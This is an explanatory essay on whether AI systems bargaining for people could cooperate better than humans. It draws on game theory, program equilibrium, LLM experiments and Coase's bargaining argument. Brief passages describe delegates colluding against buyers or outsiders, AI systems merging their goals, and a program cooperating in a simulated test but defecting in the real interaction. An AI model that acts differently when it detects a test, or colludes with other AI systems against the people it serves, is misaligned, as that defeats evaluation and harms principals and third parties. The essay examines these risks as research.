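# Could AI systems that make economic decisions for people cooperate better than people do?

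## Why people fail to cooperate, and what delegation might change

Cooperation, in the economist's sense, means acting together in a way that leaves each party better off than acting apart. People often fail at it even when they can see what they would gain. At the Slaughter oil field in west Texas, for example, different firms held leases over one 71,000-acre reservoir. Oil moves underground, so a firm that pumps quickly also draws oil from beneath its neighbours' land, and American law gave the oil to whoever brought it to the surface. The industry's remedy is unitization, in which all the leaseholders hand production to a single operator and divide the revenue. At Slaughter the attempts to form one unit failed, and the field ended up as 28 separate ones. According to Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, the producers then sank 427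 wells along the boundaries and pumped water into them, only to stop oil from crossing. The wells cost about $156 million and were not needed for production.

Some economists and computer scientists think AI could help people reach deals they now miss. They hypothesize that AI systems that buy, sell, set prices and negotiate for people could make promises the other side can check, use confidential facts without leaking them, and bargain with very little time, effort or money. Others expect such systems to fail for the same reasons people do, or to succeed in ways that harm everyone outside the deal.

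A principal is a person or organisation that has someone or something else decide on its behalf, and a delegate is an AI system that makes economic decisions for a principal. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude interview 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then set a separate Claude delegate to haggle for each of them. The delegates closed 186 deals over real belongings without asking anyone for approval. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) offers a general model of several AI systems acting for several humans, and it distinguishes cooperation from control. Delegates might cooperate well with one another and still do something their principals never wanted.

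The joint gains from a deal are the total benefit the parties would get by agreeing, compared with not agreeing. If a seller would accept as little as $7,000 for a car and a buyer would pay up to $8,000, the joint gains are $1,000. The price only determines how they split that $1,000, and if the talks break down, they get none of it.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two firms hold neighbouring leases over the same oil reservoir. Each can cooperate by pumping slowly enough to maintain the underground pressure that drives the oil out, or defect by drilling hard and draining what it can. If both cooperate, each earns 3. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Game theorists call a game with payoffs in this order a Prisoner's Dilemma.

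| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 5 |
| **A defects** | A earns 5, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore earns more by defecting whatever B does, which means that defecting strictly dominates cooperating. A doesn't need to predict B's choice or bear B any ill will to have this reason to defect. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect, and each earns 1 when each could have earned 3. They miss joint gains of 4 (6 minus 2).

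Mutual defection is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. A firm that switched to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either firm could move from 3 to 5 by defecting. A social dilemma is any situation in which each party does better by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated.

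The same arithmetic applies when the players aren't human. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) in four social dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with somewhat different payoffs. Recent models consistently defected when they met only once, whether or not they reasoned at length before answering. The paper also cites earlier studies in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. Intelligence alone therefore seems a poor reason to expect cooperation.

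Developers and users could train delegates to be kind, or tell them to be, but as Tewolde and colleagues point out, this works only where they choose to do it. Many principals would have good reason to refuse. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, give the example of an assistant that holds its user's bank details and gives freely to charity, or accepts a bad bargain because the other side asked nicely. Such an assistant would serve its user badly. The more interesting claim is that delegates could cooperate while each looks after its own principal, which requires something about the situation to change.

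### Three obstacles to agreement

A and B could talk and agree to cooperate, but three problems can get in the way: they may be unable to trust each other's promises, one side may keep facts to itself, and bargaining takes time and money.

War destroys things of value, so the political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) why rational states do not settle on terms that both would prefer to fighting. He notes that the same reasoning applies to lawsuits. Suppose two firms dispute $100,000, each has an even chance of winning, and a trial would cost each of them $20,000. Each can expect $30,000 from going to court, so both would do better with any of the many splits that give each firm more than that. Fearon argued that essentially two things can keep rational parties from reaching such a deal. They may have private information and a reason to misrepresent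 it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. He found a third explanation, that some things cannot be shared, such as a throne, less compelling because the parties can usually compensate each other in some other way.

#### Promises

In the oil game, A can promise to cooperate if B does. Suppose B believes the promise and cooperates. A now gets 3 by keeping its promise and 5 by breaking it, and the promise doesn't change those numbers. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe A. A lacks a credible commitment, which is a restriction on its own future choices that the other side has good reason to believe.

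Much of ordinary commerce works this way, because one side pays first and the other performs later. Wyse and colleagues give the example of a customer who pays a contractor to build a house that will not be ready for more than a year. Economists call this risk to the customer the hold-up problem. Wyse and colleagues think promises between AI delegates may be even less credible than promises between people, since anyone can start a delegate and shut it down at will, and a delegate that may not exist tomorrow has little reputation to protect.

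However, software can also make commitments in ways that people can't. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists tools that let people delegate increasingly sophisticated commitments to machines, including conditional ones such as "do this only if that happens". These tools include secure hardware and smart contracts, which are agreements written as code that carries itself out. Some of them need no court or other central authority. Theorists have also studied program equilibrium, in which each party submits a program that can read the other's program before acting.

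#### Private information

Private information is anything relevant to a deal that only one side knows, such as the lowest price a seller would accept. A seller who reveals that price can expect to receive no more than that, so the seller names a higher one. For the same reason, the buyer understates how much they would pay. Sometimes these bluffs prevent a deal that would have suited both.

Libecap and Wiggins blame the failures in the oil fields mainly on this obstacle. To form a unit, the firms had to agree on each lease's share of the revenue. The value of a lease depended partly on company records and the judgement of company engineers, which other firms had little reason to trust. In negotiations over the Prentice field, also in west Texas, estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60 to 100 percent, which helped to delay agreement for nine years. Firms reached agreement more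 easily during exploration, because they did not yet know which leases were valuable and so could not tell which formula would favour them.

Firms could hardly go back to that state of ignorance once the drilling had started, but an AI delegate perhaps could. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the possibility of an AI system that credibly commits to erasing whatever private information it receives. People and organisations cannot do this, since they cannot forget at will and may leak the information later. The paper suggests this idea but does not demonstrate it. Parties would also still be tempted to lie to the system in the first place, and there are theoretical limits to how well any bargaining procedure can cope with that.

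#### Transaction costs

Even honest parties who trust each other face transaction costs, the costs of finding one another, agreeing on terms, and making sure everyone keeps to them. These costs were high in the oil fields because the firms had to fix their shares permanently. Once the operator had moved the wells, nobody could tell which lease a given barrel would have come from, so the firms could not correct a bad formula later. Texas required every party to consent, which gave a reluctant firm a reason to hold out for concessions. Oklahoma let 63 percent of the parties force the rest to join, and a larger share of its production came from units than in Texas.

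*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on cheaper bargaining. The title refers to Ronald Coase, the economist most associated with the idea that people could bargain their way out of many cooperation problems if bargaining cost nothing. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI systems that act for people to dramatically reduce the costs of searching, communicating and writing contracts. They also expect new frictions, such as congestion and prices that are harder to read, and they call the net effect on welfare an empirical question.

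### The remedies people already have

People already have remedies for these obstacles. Tewolde and colleagues compare four, all older than AI. Repetition means that the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, so a supplier who cheats a customer loses that customer's future business. Reputation means that each party keeps meeting new partners who can see how it treated earlier ones, as buyers can when they read a seller's ratings. Contracts attach payments to what each party does, as when roommates agree that whoever leaves a mess pays the cleaner. A mediator is a third party to which players can delegate their decisions, on conditions known to all.

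Each of these changes firm A's calculation. Suppose the game is repeated, with a better than even chance of another round after each one, and B would answer a betrayal by defecting from then on. A gains 2 once by defecting (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). On average there is more than one later round, so A can expect to lose more than it gains. Reputation works the same way, except that strangers do the punishing.

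A contract can make cooperation the better choice in a single round, whatever the other firm does. If a firm that defects alone must pay the other 2.5, defecting against a cooperator earns it 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating against a defector earns 2.5 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 from defecting too.

A mediator can get both firms to cooperate without payments. It announces that it will cooperate for both firms if both let it decide, and defect for a firm if only that firm does. If B lets the mediator decide, A gets 3 by doing the same and at most 1 by deciding for itself. If B decides for itself and defects, A gets 1 whether it uses the mediator or defects on its own.

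Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that whenever every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each of the four remedies can support that outcome as an equilibrium. This guarantees that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but the players still have to find it, and mutual defection may remain an equilibrium too. In practice, the remedies also depend on conditions outside the model. Repetition does little for someone selling a house once. Reputation requires an honest record, a contract requires someone who can see whether a party broke it, and a mediator requires everybody's trust. Delegates would be useful if they could supply these conditions where people find them missing or too expensive.

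### What "better than people" would have to mean

Testing whether delegates could cooperate better than people requires a measure of how well people do. One of the best comes from Larsen (2020), *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, which studied about 265,000 negotiations between professionals in the American wholesale used-car trade. Each car goes through an auction first, and if the highest bid falls short of the seller's secret minimum, the auction house arranges for the seller and the highest bidder to bargain by telephone. Larsen used the auction prices to estimate the most that buyers would have paid, and sellers' responses to those prices to set bounds on the least they would have accepted.

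About 35 percent of the negotiations failed. Some of these failures were harmless, because the seller valued the car more than the buyer did. But in 17 to 24 percent of all negotiations, the buyer valued the car more and the parties still didn't reach a deal. Through these failures, professional bargainers lost 12 to 23 percent of the available gains. *The losses from failed negotiations* (Larsen 2019) estimates the loss at several hundred dollars to more than $1,000 a car, on cars that tend to sell for $6,000 to $10,000.

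A delegate in this market would have to capture a larger share than that. There seems to be room, since Larsen attributes only about $9 to $59 of the loss per car to private information itself. It is less clear how much of the rest anyone could recover, because the ideal procedure in the comparison assumes that everyone knows the likely range of everyone else's valuations, and bargainers on the telephone do not.

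The share of joint gains is easy to compute when the payoffs are known. It is the total the parties achieved minus the total they would get without an agreement, divided by the best possible total minus that same no-agreement total. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, uses a similar scale, on which 0 means that everyone defected and 1 means full cooperation. Without any of the four remedies, the six language models averaged 0.072. Wyse and colleagues had language models trade coloured chips to cross a board, and divided the players' combined score by the maximum of 140 points without subtracting what the players could get without an agreement. On some of their boards each player can reach the goal alone, so a pair can score well without cooperating.

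Two parties can also capture a high share of the joint gains while one of them ends up worse off than without cooperation. In the oil game, if A earns 5 and B earns 0, the share is (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75, yet B would have earned more if neither had cooperated. Wyse and colleagues therefore check separately whether both players beat what they could have got alone, and any test of delegates needs a similar check. Asking the principals whether they are satisfied can't replace it, because people may not notice that they got a worse deal. In a side experiment, Anthropic found that people represented by a weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair.

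The total should also include effects on people outside the deal. Suppose A and B are shops, and "cooperating" means they stop undercutting each other. The shops gain 4 between them. If their customers lose 5 through higher prices, the agreement causes a net loss of 1, even though the shops' delegates cooperated successfully.

The comparison also has to hold the situation fixed. If the delegates have an enforceable contract and the people do not, a better result may be due to the contract. So "better than people" should mean that delegates capture a larger share of the joint gains than people do in the same situation, with the same remedies available, after counting losses to outsiders.

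Opinions differ widely on whether delegates could pass that test. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that principals could all gain by leaving decisions to AI representatives whose commitments others can verify. Economists such as Shahidi and colleagues put more weight on cheaper bargaining. Sceptics argue that delegates inherit the conflicts of the people they serve. Others warn that delegates may cooperate or commit too well. Sellers' delegates could collude against buyers, and delegates that can make believable promises can also make believable threats.

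## The case from commitment: delegates that can read each other's rules

In the oil game, A could make its promise to cooperate believable by giving up the power to break it. One way to do that is to let somebody else decide, as people did long before AI systems existed.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator with instructions he cannot change can hold out for more than one who is free to give way, provided the other side knows he cannot change them. An agent may also have its own reasons to do what its principal would not. A motorist who threatens to sue over a dented door is probably bluffing, since the lawsuit would cost more than the repair. An insurance company settles thousands of such claims and has a reputation to protect, so its threat is easier to believe, and the motorist does better by leaving the claim to the insurer.

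In *Observable Contracts* (1991), Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai model games in which each player hires an agent to play, and everyone can see the terms on which the others hired theirs. Players can then reach cooperative outcomes in equilibrium that they couldn't reach by playing the game themselves. For example, each oil firm might hire a manager and pay a bonus only if the firm earns at least 3. If B's manager cooperates, A's manager gets the bonus whether he cooperates (A earns 3) or defects (A earns 5), so he has no reason to defect. A could give him a positive reason to cooperate by paying slightly more for earning exactly 3. If B tries to take advantage by openly hiring a manager on terms that reward defecting, A's manager sees that the bonus is out of reach and may as well defect too. B then earns 1 instead of 3.

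All of this depends on B seeing A's contract. Michael Katz found in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) that, in the simplest cases, the effect disappears when contracts are secret. B's manager can't respond to terms that nobody outside firm A has seen. So A might as well pay its manager to defect, since that earns A 5 instead of 3 if B's manager cooperates. B can work this out, and both managers end up defecting, just as the firms would have done without them.

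Firms have trouble escaping Katz's problem because A can show B a signed contract and then privately amend it. If the delegate is a program, B could in principle read the rules that will make the decision rather than a document about them. DiGiovanni suggests in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that advanced AI systems might be able to make many commitments that people cannot. For instance, a developer could retrain a system to follow a particular rule, then use tools that examine its inner workings to convince the other side that the rule is there. A system could also hand its remaining decisions to a successor built to follow the rule.

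### A program that cooperates with its own copy

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a game in which two firms each submit a computer program that chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Neither firm can change its program after submitting it, and each program receives the full text of the other before choosing. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither firm could earn more by submitting a different program while the other firm's program stays the same.

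A program can be written to cooperate if the other program's text is identical to its own and defect otherwise. If both firms submit this program, both programs cooperate and each firm earns 3. If B submits a different program, A's program defects and B earns at most 1. B therefore has no reason to switch, and neither does A.

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, A's choice stays the same whatever B does, which is why defecting pays. Here A's choice depends on B's program, so B can't defect without making A defect too. The firms can cooperate without trusting each other, meeting again, or having a court that could punish a cheat. But they need to be sure that the text they read is the program that will run, which is hard to check for a real delegate.

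Several people came up with this copy program independently. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces it back to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. An obvious weakness is that the two texts must match exactly. If B's programmer adds a comment, which has no effect on what the program does, both programs defect (an example used in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, 2016). They also defect if one programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if they differ, defect, otherwise cooperate".

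Two firms that talk beforehand could agree on the text. Programmers who have never met are unlikely to write the same one by chance, especially for anything more complicated than the Prisoner's Dilemma. A programmer could list several acceptable texts, but somebody would have to keep the list up to date. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

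Looser checks of a program's text are easy to fool. Caspar Oesterheld, who wrote the 2022 note, described an early tournament for such programs in an interview (Filan 2026, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*). Many entries searched the other program for particular words as a sign that it would cooperate. He recalls that the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

### Cooperating on proof

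Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that responds to what the other program will do, regardless of how that program is written. Their program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate back.

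Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains why this circular requirement doesn't lead both to defect. According to the theorem, if a system of proof can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P itself. This is less trivial than it sounds, since no consistent system of this kind can prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

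Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose P has a proof. Then each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. FairBot's rule is to cooperate when it finds such a proof. So both cooperate, and P is true.
3. These two steps rely only on the programs' own rules, so the proof system can carry them out. It can therefore establish that if P has a proof, P is true.
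4. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. Both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

As described, FairBot might search for a proof forever. Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that only try proofs up to a set length. Oesterheld says in the Filan interview that the programs still cooperate if both search far enough, even if their limits differ. Another variant, which avoids Löb's theorem, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will cooperate". When two copies of it meet, the two halves of that sentence are equivalent, so the proof is easy.

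Barasz and colleagues found one fault in FairBot. It cooperates with programs that always cooperate, earning 3 when it could earn 5 by defecting. Their stricter program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but takes advantage of programs that never retaliate. Oesterheld is less sure that cooperating with programs that always cooperate is a mistake. A rival could choose at random between such a program and one that tests how you treat it. Taking advantage of the first could then leave you much worse off against the second.

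### Cooperating by running the other program

Instead of proving something about the other program, a program could simply run it and copy what it does. If both programs try this, however, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, which runs B's, and neither ever reaches a decision. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed this with a small amount of chance. His program has two instructions:

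1. With a small probability ε (the Greek letter epsilon), cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one, and do whatever it does.

Suppose both firms submit this program with ε = 0.1. A's program has a 10 percent chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it starts a copy of B's program, which also has a 10 percent chance of cooperating at once and otherwise starts a copy of A's. Each level of the chain has a 10 percent chance of being the last, so the chain is certain to end, after 10 levels on average (1/ε in general). The last program in the chain always cooperates, and each program above it copies the one below. Both firms therefore cooperate every time, and each earns 3.

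B might instead submit a program that always defects. With probability ε, A's program cooperates without running B's, and B earns 5. Otherwise A's program runs B's, which defects, so A's program defects too and B earns 1. On average B earns 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε. A earns 1 − ε on average, slightly less than the 1 it would earn by always defecting.

| ε | Average levels | Unconditional defector earns | Simulation program earns against it | Two simulation programs each earn |
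|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 | 0.67 | 3 |

A smaller ε gives defectors less but takes more computation. Always defecting earns less than 3 whenever ε is below 1/2, so it might seem that any such ε would do. But B could also submit a program that defects only occasionally. Say it cooperates with probability q. A's program then cooperates with probability p = ε + (1 − ε)q. B earns 3 when both cooperate, 5 when only A does, 1 when neither does and 0 when only B does, which gives an average of

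1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

If q = 1, B always cooperates and earns 3. When ε = 0.4, B does best by cooperating about five times in six, which earns roughly 3.02. The slope of the formula at q = 1 is 1 − 3ε, and the slope decreases as q rises. So if ε is at most 1/3, B's earnings rise with q all the way to 1, and B does best by always cooperating.

This covers every program B could submit. B's program receives the same input whether A's program is testing it or playing for real, so all that matters is how often it cooperates with A's program. The limit of 1/3 comes from the payoffs in the oil game. Oesterheld's note gives 2/3 for a version in which defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5.

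Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The simulation program achieves something similar in a single round, with simulated play taking the place of a long relationship between the firms.

The argument fails if B's program can tell a test from the actual interaction, because it could then cooperate in the test and defect afterwards. Programs in the model cannot tell the two apart, but a real delegate with a clock or an internet connection might be able to.

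Simulation is also harder with three players. A program with two opponents has to run both, and each of those runs two more (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). Every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so for small ε the expected number grows without limit. A program could instead simulate one opponent picked at random. But if that opponent defects, the program can't distinguish cheating from punishing the third player for cheating, so it may be unable to determine whom to punish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers. Each program can then control how deep the simulations go, so it can simulate any number of opponents and still finish. They also prove that without the shared numbers, programs that only simulate each other cannot reach every outcome that copy programs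 can.

Oesterheld's note shows that FairBot, which uses proofs, cooperates with the simulation program, even though two slightly different copy programs fail to cooperate with each other. The simulation program's rules guarantee that it will cooperate if FairBot does, so FairBot's search for a proof succeeds much as it would against a copy. PrudentBot also cooperates with the simulation program, as long as it tolerates that program's small chance ε of cooperating with a defector. Programmers could therefore work separately, and even use different methods, and still write programs that cooperate.

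### From short programs to real delegates

Firms are likely to use large neural networks as delegates, and nobody can read a network's enormous number of numerical settings as rules. Cooper and colleagues think it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about such a system's output. They consider simulation more practical because it only requires being able to run the other program. But a firm that lets a rival run its delegate also lets the rival question the delegate at leisure. Oesterheld notes that firms that trade by algorithm keep their programs secret, because one firm's gain is usually another's loss.

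Lin, Zhu and colleagues suggest a way around the problem in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025). The delegate writes a short program in ordinary code that makes the decision, and the other side's language model reads the program. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests how well language models can read such programs.

Transparency could help delegates cooperate long before it is complete. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, model programs that receive only partial information about each other, such as which family of models the other belongs to. The firms play the ordinary game if their programs learn nothing about each other, as with Katz's secret contracts, and Tennenholtz's game if they learn everything. Between these extremes, in experiments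 with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in a simulated population where programs that earned more became more common. However, the experiments used only small sets of simple programs.

### Cooperating with something similar

One kind of partial information is a measure of how alike two delegates are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, a 2022 preprint by Oesterheld and others, develops a theory in which each delegate receives a single number measuring how much it differs from the other, and bases its decision on that number. A delegate might cooperate if the difference is small and defect if it is large. If B replaces its delegate with one that defects, the measured difference goes up and A's delegate defects in response. As with the copy program, B can't cheat without being punished, but a stray comment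 in the code no longer prevents cooperation. The measure has to detect the differences that affect behavior, however. A poor measure could give a low difference score to a delegate that resembles its opponent in everything except its final move.

Some philosophers think similarity gives two players a reason to cooperate even if neither can respond to the other. If A and B are exact copies facing the same situation, they will choose the same action, so A can expect 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Supporters of evidential decision theory accept this reasoning because A's choice is evidence about B's. Supporters of causal decision theory reject it because A's choice does not cause B's, and A earns more by defecting whatever B does. They can still accept the reasoning behind FairBot and the copy program, because in those cases A's program does affect what B's program does.

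In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to players that are only partly alike. Their equilibrium concept uses a number b, the probability that B will change its strategy in the same way if A changes its own. If both firms are cooperating and A switches to defecting, B also defects with probability b and A earns 1. Otherwise A earns 5. A's average is 5 − 4b, which is less than 3 when b is above 1/2. If A can also defect occasionally, b has to be higher. Raising A's chance of defecting by a small amount p adds 2p to its average earnings, but if B does the same, B's change takes away about 3p. So b must be at least 2/3 for A to gain nothing by it. The concept is the same as ordinary equilibrium when b is 0, and when b is 1 it requires the players to choose the best outcome they can reach by all doing the same thing.

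Kundu and colleagues also told nine language models how similar they were to their opponent, from 0 to 100 percent, and had them play a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Six of the models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent similarity, in 7 out of 10 trials, and not at all at 100 percent. The models' written reasoning suggests that those that cooperated mostly thought it was in their own interest. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to similarity scores that were random noise. An opponent could easily deceive a delegate that can't tell a genuine score from a meaningless one, so in practice someone would have to vouch for the score.

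### Merging

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, proposed a more radical form of commitment in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost, for example by merging* (2019). AI systems could combine their goals and become a single agent, which he thought would probably let them coordinate far more easily than people, and on a larger scale. People can't do anything like this. Even when two companies merge, their managers and shareholders still have their own interests.

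In the oil game, the two firms' delegates might build a successor together, each checking the work, and then give it control of both leases. Suppose its goal is to maximise an equally weighted average of the firms' earnings. Mutual cooperation scores 3, one-sided defection scores 2.5, and mutual defection scores 1, so the successor cooperates for both firms. Neither firm has to worry that the other will break a promise, because the successor now makes the decisions.

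The weights matter, though. If the successor puts a weight of w on A's earnings, having A defect while B cooperates scores 5w, which is more than the 3 from mutual cooperation if w is above 0.6. B would never agree to such a weight, because it would earn 0 and could get 1 by refusing to merge. Dividing a fixed sum of money is more awkward. A successor that maximises a weighted average gives all the money to whichever firm has the larger weight, and with equal weights it has no reason to prefer one division over another, so the firms would have to settle the division separately. Merging removes the problem of broken promises, but the firms still have to bargain, and DiGiovanni lists the goals of a jointly trained successor among the things that AI systems might bargain over.

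It's also unclear how today's delegates could merge in this sense. A language model has no formula for its goals that somebody could average with another model's, and its principal might object to losing a delegate that worked only for them. Merging is perhaps best seen as an extreme that better commitment methods might approach.

### Which equilibrium?

Reading each other's rules makes cooperation possible, along with many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved what game theorists call a folk theorem, which Cooper and colleagues restate. Under the theorem, players who submit programs can reach in equilibrium any outcome that gives each of them at least as much as the others could limit them to. In the oil game, a firm can always guarantee itself at least 1 by defecting, so any achievable result that gives both firms at least 1 is an equilibrium for some pair of programs.

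Some of these results favor one player. Oesterheld gives the example of two programs under which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60 percent of the time. With the oil payoffs, if A is the one that sometimes defects, it earns 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 and B earns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. B accepts this because A's program will always defect if B submits any other program, and B would then earn at most 1. The firms capture 90 percent of the possible joint gains (5.6 − 2 = 3.6 out of 4), but A gets most of them.

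Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If A submits a program that always defects, B can do no better than to defect as well. Firms that expect each other to defect can therefore still fail to cooperate, even if both could have written FairBot.

Some programs also behave quite differently from what their descriptions suggest. Critch, Dennis and Russell explored several examples in a 2022 paper on the design of institutions. A program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect sounds friendlier than FairBot, which defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation. Yet two copies of the friendlier-sounding program defect against each other. Each looks for a proof that the other defects, so the argument from Löb's theorem now leads to defection. The argument works the same way for either action, and copies of both programs do whatever they are trying to prove,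 so a programmer who wants cooperation has to make the program look for a proof of cooperation.

Critch and his co-authors left open what happens when the friendlier program meets the FairBot type. Duclaux and colleagues have now settled this with what they call a transposition argument, and they checked their proofs with software. An argument of this kind starts by assuming that both programs search proofs up to the same length. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, so a proof that the friendlier program cooperates would become an equally long proof that FairBot defects. But FairBot would find the first proof and cooperate, making the second proof's conclusion false. A sound proof system can't prove false statements, so the first proof can't exist, and FairBot defects. By the same reasoning, the friendlier program never finds a proof that FairBot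 defects, so it cooperates. With the oil payoffs, the friendlier program earns 0 and FairBot earns 5.

Programmers can avoid these traps by studying them, but a harder problem is that two firms may prefer different equilibria. Suppose A writes a copy program that carries out the 3.8 and 1.8 split, while B writes one that carries out equal cooperation. The programs don't match, so both defect and each firm earns 1, although both firms wanted to cooperate. FairBot and the simulation program help when there is one obvious way to cooperate, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they do less to settle how two parties should divide a surplus. DiGiovanni's model therefore does not assume that AI systems will reach an equilibrium. Two systems may commit to incompatible demands, such as 50 percent for one and 70 percent for the other, and each may hurry to commit first.

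## The case from cheaper bargaining

Credible commitments help people who are already negotiating, but many never start because finding the other side and settling terms would take more time and money than the deal is worth. If bargaining through delegates took almost none of either, people might reach many of these agreements without becoming more trusting or generous.

### Coase's argument

Economists in the 1950s usually thought that if a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, the government should tax the factory, make it pay damages or make it move. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, replied that stopping the smoke harms the factory, so the aim should be to avoid the greater harm.

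In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and a third steer destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, keeping the third steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer would pay up to $3 a year to be rid of the steer, so a rancher who keeps it gives up that $3. The steer costs him the same either way, so the law affects who pays whom but not how many cattle he keeps.

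The two can also find solutions that a simple rule about damages wouldn't produce. Suppose the farmer clears $2 a year from a field and the cattle destroy $3 of its crop, which the rancher has to pay for. If the rancher pays the farmer $2.50 to leave the field unplanted, both are 50 cents better off.

The economist George Stigler later gave the name "Coase theorem" to this result, that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach whatever arrangement creates the most wealth, regardless of who held which rights at the start. Coase never thought that real bargaining was free. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) calls Coase's discussion of negotiated solutions little more than a "convenient fiction", meant to expose the errors in the usual case for taxes. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), Coase called the theorem a stepping stone towards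 studying economies where bargaining is costly. In those economies, he said, people don't make an exchange that would cost more to arrange than it would gain them, and government action may work better than private negotiation.

He also pointed out that money cuts these costs. Under barter, a baker who wants shoes has to find a shoemaker who wants bread. Delegates could be another invention that cuts these costs.

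### Two hundred neighbours and a noisy fan

Suppose a bakery runs a loud fan all night beside 200 households. A quiet fan would cost $12,000. Each household would pay up to $100 for quiet, or $20,000 in total, so replacing the fan would create joint gains of $8,000. The law allows the noise, so the households would have to pay the bakery to stop it.

The households would first need to find out how much each would pay, agree on shares, negotiate with the bakery and collect the money. If this takes each household two hours and people value their time at $25 an hour, bargaining costs $10,000. That is more than the $8,000 they could gain, so bargaining isn't worthwhile and the noise continues.

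Now suppose each household has a delegate that already knows roughly what quiet is worth to it and can bargain for $1 of computing and attention. Bargaining then costs $200 in total. The delegates could agree that each household pays the bakery $70, for a total of $14,000. The bakery buys the fan and keeps $2,000, and each household ends up $29 better off.

If the households had a legal right to quiet, the bakery would buy the fan anyway, because paying 200 households $100 each to accept the noise would cost more.

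| | Bargaining costs $50 per household | Bargaining costs $1 per household |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery may make noise** | Noise continues | Households pay for a quiet fan |
| **Households have a right to quiet** | Bakery pays for a quiet fan | Bakery pays for a quiet fan |

The law determines whether the street is quiet when bargaining is expensive, but only who pays when bargaining is cheap. Delegates could also make worthwhile deals that are too small for people to think about. On this street, they could profitably settle any dispute with joint gains between $200 and $10,000, all of which the households would leave alone if they had to bargain themselves.

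### Krier's proposal

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, extends this reasoning to much of public life. He argues that governments make blunt rules partly because officials can't know what each person wants in each situation, and partly because people couldn't bargain with each other directly. He imagines everyone having a personal delegate that learns, for example, that the person it represents tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays.

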